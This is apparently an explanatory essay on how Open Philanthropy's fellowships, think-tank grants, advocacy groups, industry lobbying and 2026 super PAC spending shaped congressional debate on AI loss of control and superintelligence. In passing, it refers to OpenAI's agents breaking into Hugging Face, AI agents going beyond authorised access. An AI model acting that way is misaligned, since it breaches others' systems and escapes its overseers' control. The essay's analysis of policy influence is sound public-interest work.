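Mike Levine, a spokesman for the donor organisation Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources and would give an advantage to start-ups building weaker systems, which would be exempt. Whether this is true depends on where Congress sets the threshold. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill-switch bill, for instance, would cover only very expensive systems that already earned a lot of money. But a start-up that wanted to catch up with the leaders would eventually cross any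 such threshold.

#### Replies to the charge

People with no AI product to sell gave the same warnings. Bengio and Russell were university professors when they testified. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke freely, and Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic. The blogger Zvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage their employees from discussing the danger, which would make little sense if the warnings were marketing. He notes that most of the people willing to discuss the danger in recorded interviews had already left their companies.

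Zvi himself believes the danger is serious. The silence he describes is not complete, since two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. His argument is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but an executive who repeats it to a senator may still have a commercial reason to do so.

The licensing theory also fits poorly with the companies' behaviour. IBM opposed a licensing agency in 2023, and so did Jack Clark of Anthropic, who wrote that June that licences looked "like picking winners". Altman proposed licences that year, but by 2025 he told the Senate that European-style approval would be disastrous. Talk of catastrophe continued after the companies stopped asking for licences, though it should have faded if it had been a way to win them. Members questioned witnesses about superintelligence seven weeks after Altman's second appearance,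 and two senators put loss of control into a bill that September.

A sceptic could reply that the companies had started something they could no longer control. The capture argument also remains more plausible for some companies than for others. Anthropic has kept asking for federal rules and has paid for campaigns supporting them, and the bill it drafted in October 2026 would override some state laws. Its rivals could reasonably suspect that it prefers rules it helped write. But a company can have a selfish reason to support a good rule, so Congress would still need to judge the rule on its merits.

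There is only weak evidence that talk of extinction crowded out other subjects. The Senate roadmap and the House task force's report both gave far more space to jobs, research and competition than to AGI. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND Corporation spokesman, told Politico that analysts could discuss catastrophe and other harms at the same time. Congress has discussed both and has passed little legislation on either.

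### Fellows paid by donors and by companies

Politico's report was mainly about Open Philanthropy, which is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization has close links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about existential risk. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

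The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a Good Ventures grant page, puts the cost of the first group at $2,869,940. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon a further $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

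Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who ran the closed forums with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. At least two fellows were in the room for the first forum, where reporters were not allowed.

A 1970 law lets non-profits pay people who work temporarily in government. Still, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because the fellows might help write laws that affected their backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but he told Politico that any profit would go back into philanthropy.

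Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that the fellowship had no policy goals, did not test applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not send fellows to particular offices. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that the programme valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot argued that Congress needed its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Congress had lacked its own technology assessment office since closing it in 1995.

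Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies also helped to fund, through a science non-profit, fellows serving as congressional AI staff. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists six fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who went to the Senate Banking Committee and to the offices of Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Heinrich and Rounds.

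Heinrich and Rounds therefore had fellows from both programmes. With Young and Schumer, they later published a roadmap in which they asked for billions in research funding and devoted one paragraph to AGI. If Horizon's purpose was to make catastrophic risks the senators' top priority, it did not succeed. The senators might not have included the paragraph on AGI without the fellows, but nobody can tell from the finished text.

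### Think tanks and campaigners

Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks were much larger than its spending on fellows. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND received over $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The heads of both organisations testified at the House Science Committee's hearing that June, where the chair was mostly interested in China and innovation. Toner was working at CSET in 2024 when she warned senators about extinction. CSET and RAND say donors do not influence their conclusions.

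Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI in April 2023. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told recipients that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. A spokesman for RAND, which Open Philanthropy funded, said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. Altman also proposed licences to the Senate four weeks later, before Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework in September.

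Advocacy groups had less money but made larger demands. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, but its lobbying arm spent only $80,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, according to a press article reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali. Other groups relied on expert speakers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified to the House about two races with China, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was due to address senators at Sanders's private briefing in September 2026.

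ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, has described its own work in the most detail. It says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff about the risk of extinction since mid-2025. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a total of more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. If each office belonged to a different member, that would be about a sixth of Congress. But the first figure includes staff, and what a junior aide hears may never reach the member.

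In Britain, ControlAI has a coalition of more than 110 lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. Their signatures show what they were willing to say after the group approached them, while the number of American briefings shows only that the group got meetings.

Campaigners found it easier to get meetings after Coxon resigned. Nate Soares, who has long warned about superintelligence, told a reporter that he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention. Zvi recounts that when Soares arranged to see one representative that September, about six members came through the room and asked basic questions, such as how much time was left. They came because of the news rather than his campaigning, but he was ready with an explanation and a policy, which they lacked.

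The change also reached groups that had not always worried about extinction. In September 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen helped hold a briefing on the harm that existing AI did to civil rights, partly to counter the influence of effective altruists. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the incident a "historic inflection point" and asked for an immediate investigation.

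### Lobbying and election money

The technology industry spent far more on lobbying than the campaigners did. In 2023 Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent over $10 million, together at least 500 times as much as the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. These companies also lobby on tax, competition and many other subjects, so the ratio exaggerates the difference on AI. But the legal definition of lobbying covers only conversations about specific laws, so it leaves out much of what companies do to build relationships in Washington.

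In 2026 an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell, according to Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026). Members of Congress were then preparing a federal bill, and the companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Another group, IFC, took aides as far as a five-star hotel in London. Twelve of its 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, according to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026).

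OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. The rise coincided with the break-in, Coxon's resignation and the new bills, so the companies were probably responding to Congress at least as much as influencing it. The total also includes spending by Anthropic, which wanted more regulation, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation.

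The industry was divided over elections as well. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began with $50 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) The group wanted a single, light national approach to AI and planned to spend up to $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its advertisements often avoided mentioning AI and discussed subjects such as immigration instead.

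Anthropic backed the other side, giving $40 million to Public First, a network that supported candidates who wanted stricter rules (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Some donors joined in response to Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi (2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*) that he stepped in because he feared a rich and ruthless opponent would frighten politicians into silence.

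In June 2026, Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for the House. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October the group had given $200,000 in support to Moran, a sponsor of the kill-switch bill.

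Published totals for the election differ widely. Gage uses federal filings up to 6 November, while NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* includes figures from the groups themselves.

| Source and date | Groups favouring stricter rules | Groups favouring lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Curi, mid-October | $48 million, including individual donors | Not given |
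| Hashim and Irwin, mid-October | Not given | $28.4 million |
| Gage, 6 November | $44.4 million | $27.9 million |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | Over $63 million (Public First only) | At least $54 million |

Groups favouring stricter rules spent more than their opponents, according to the two counts that cover both sides. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns on AI security, told POGO in October that "all of the money" was on the side that wanted no regulation. That was fair of lobbying in 2023, but not of spending on the 2026 elections.

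Some groups favouring stricter rules were mainly concerned with who controls AI, not with superintelligence. Gage's total of $44.4 million includes two of them, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which drew support from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

The results also don't show what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. Gage warns that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing.

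Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes how OpenAI's leaders called for federal safety rules while a group Brockman had helped to fund was supporting candidates who opposed restrictions. OpenAI said that he and his wife had donated in a personal capacity. He withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

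Election money came too late to explain why members first discussed loss of control. Leading the Future started in 2025, and Public First was formed in response. By then Blumenthal had been talking about extinction for two years. The money may matter more to what happens next, because it affects who will sit in Congress in 2027 and what candidates think is safe to say.

### How to tell influence from coincidence

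Donors and campaigners wanted Congress to discuss extreme risk, and some members later did. This would also have happened if members had only read the news. Staff movements, the reuse of testimony in bills, and changes in what members say after a briefing could help distinguish the influence of donors and campaigners from that of the news.

Of the proposed explanations, staff moves are the best documented. Horizon's placements are on record, and the Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time. The charity adviser Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. These facts show that fellows had access to policymakers, but not that they influenced them. Blumenthal's office would not tell Politico whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Offices already interested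 in AI are also more likely to want an AI fellow. A fair test would compare offices that took fellows with offices that wanted one but did not get one.

*From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026) looks for the reuse of testimony by comparing a bill before and after a hearing. It groups the edits into policy changes, then uses a language model to find the speeches relevant to each change. The model scores each speech from 0 to 3 on how early it raised the point, how much it added and how closely it matched the new text. In a trial on a 2017 nuclear waste bill, testimony seemed to influence technical provisions, mostly through how witnesses described the problem and less often through their exact words.

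Nobody appears to have applied this method to bills on AI and loss of control. Doing so would be difficult because the method requires a version of the bill from after the hearing, and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill has not left its committee. The nuclear waste result also suggests that a simple search for copied phrases would miss most of the influence. Similar demands don't prove influence, either. Ten days after Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, Greg Casar and 18 colleagues demanded public hearings on it. They may have followed the group's lead, but most members would think of hearings first after such an incident.

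The most convincing evidence would be a change in what members said after a briefing, particularly if a group briefed different offices in different months. A researcher could then check whether members began to speak about superintelligence soon after their own briefing or all at once when the news broke. That would require names and dates, because a researcher can't work out the order of events from the total number of meetings.

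The evidence so far is a few cases in which members or others have described what moved them. Jill Tokuda told Beall in 2025 that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, according to Transformer. Mitt Romney said in September 2023 that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later he proposed a framework for preventing AI-enabled attacks, including biological ones, which had been Alstott's subject. The word "underscored" suggests that Romney was already afraid, so the testimony may have strengthened an existing concern.

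The most direct case is Casar, who, according to Zvi, became convinced of the existential risk by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and went on to sponsor the House version of the ban on superintelligence. Zvi's account is second-hand and sympathetic to Soares and Yudkowsky. He thinks the book prepared Casar to act once the break-in and Coxon's resignation had made the subject urgent.
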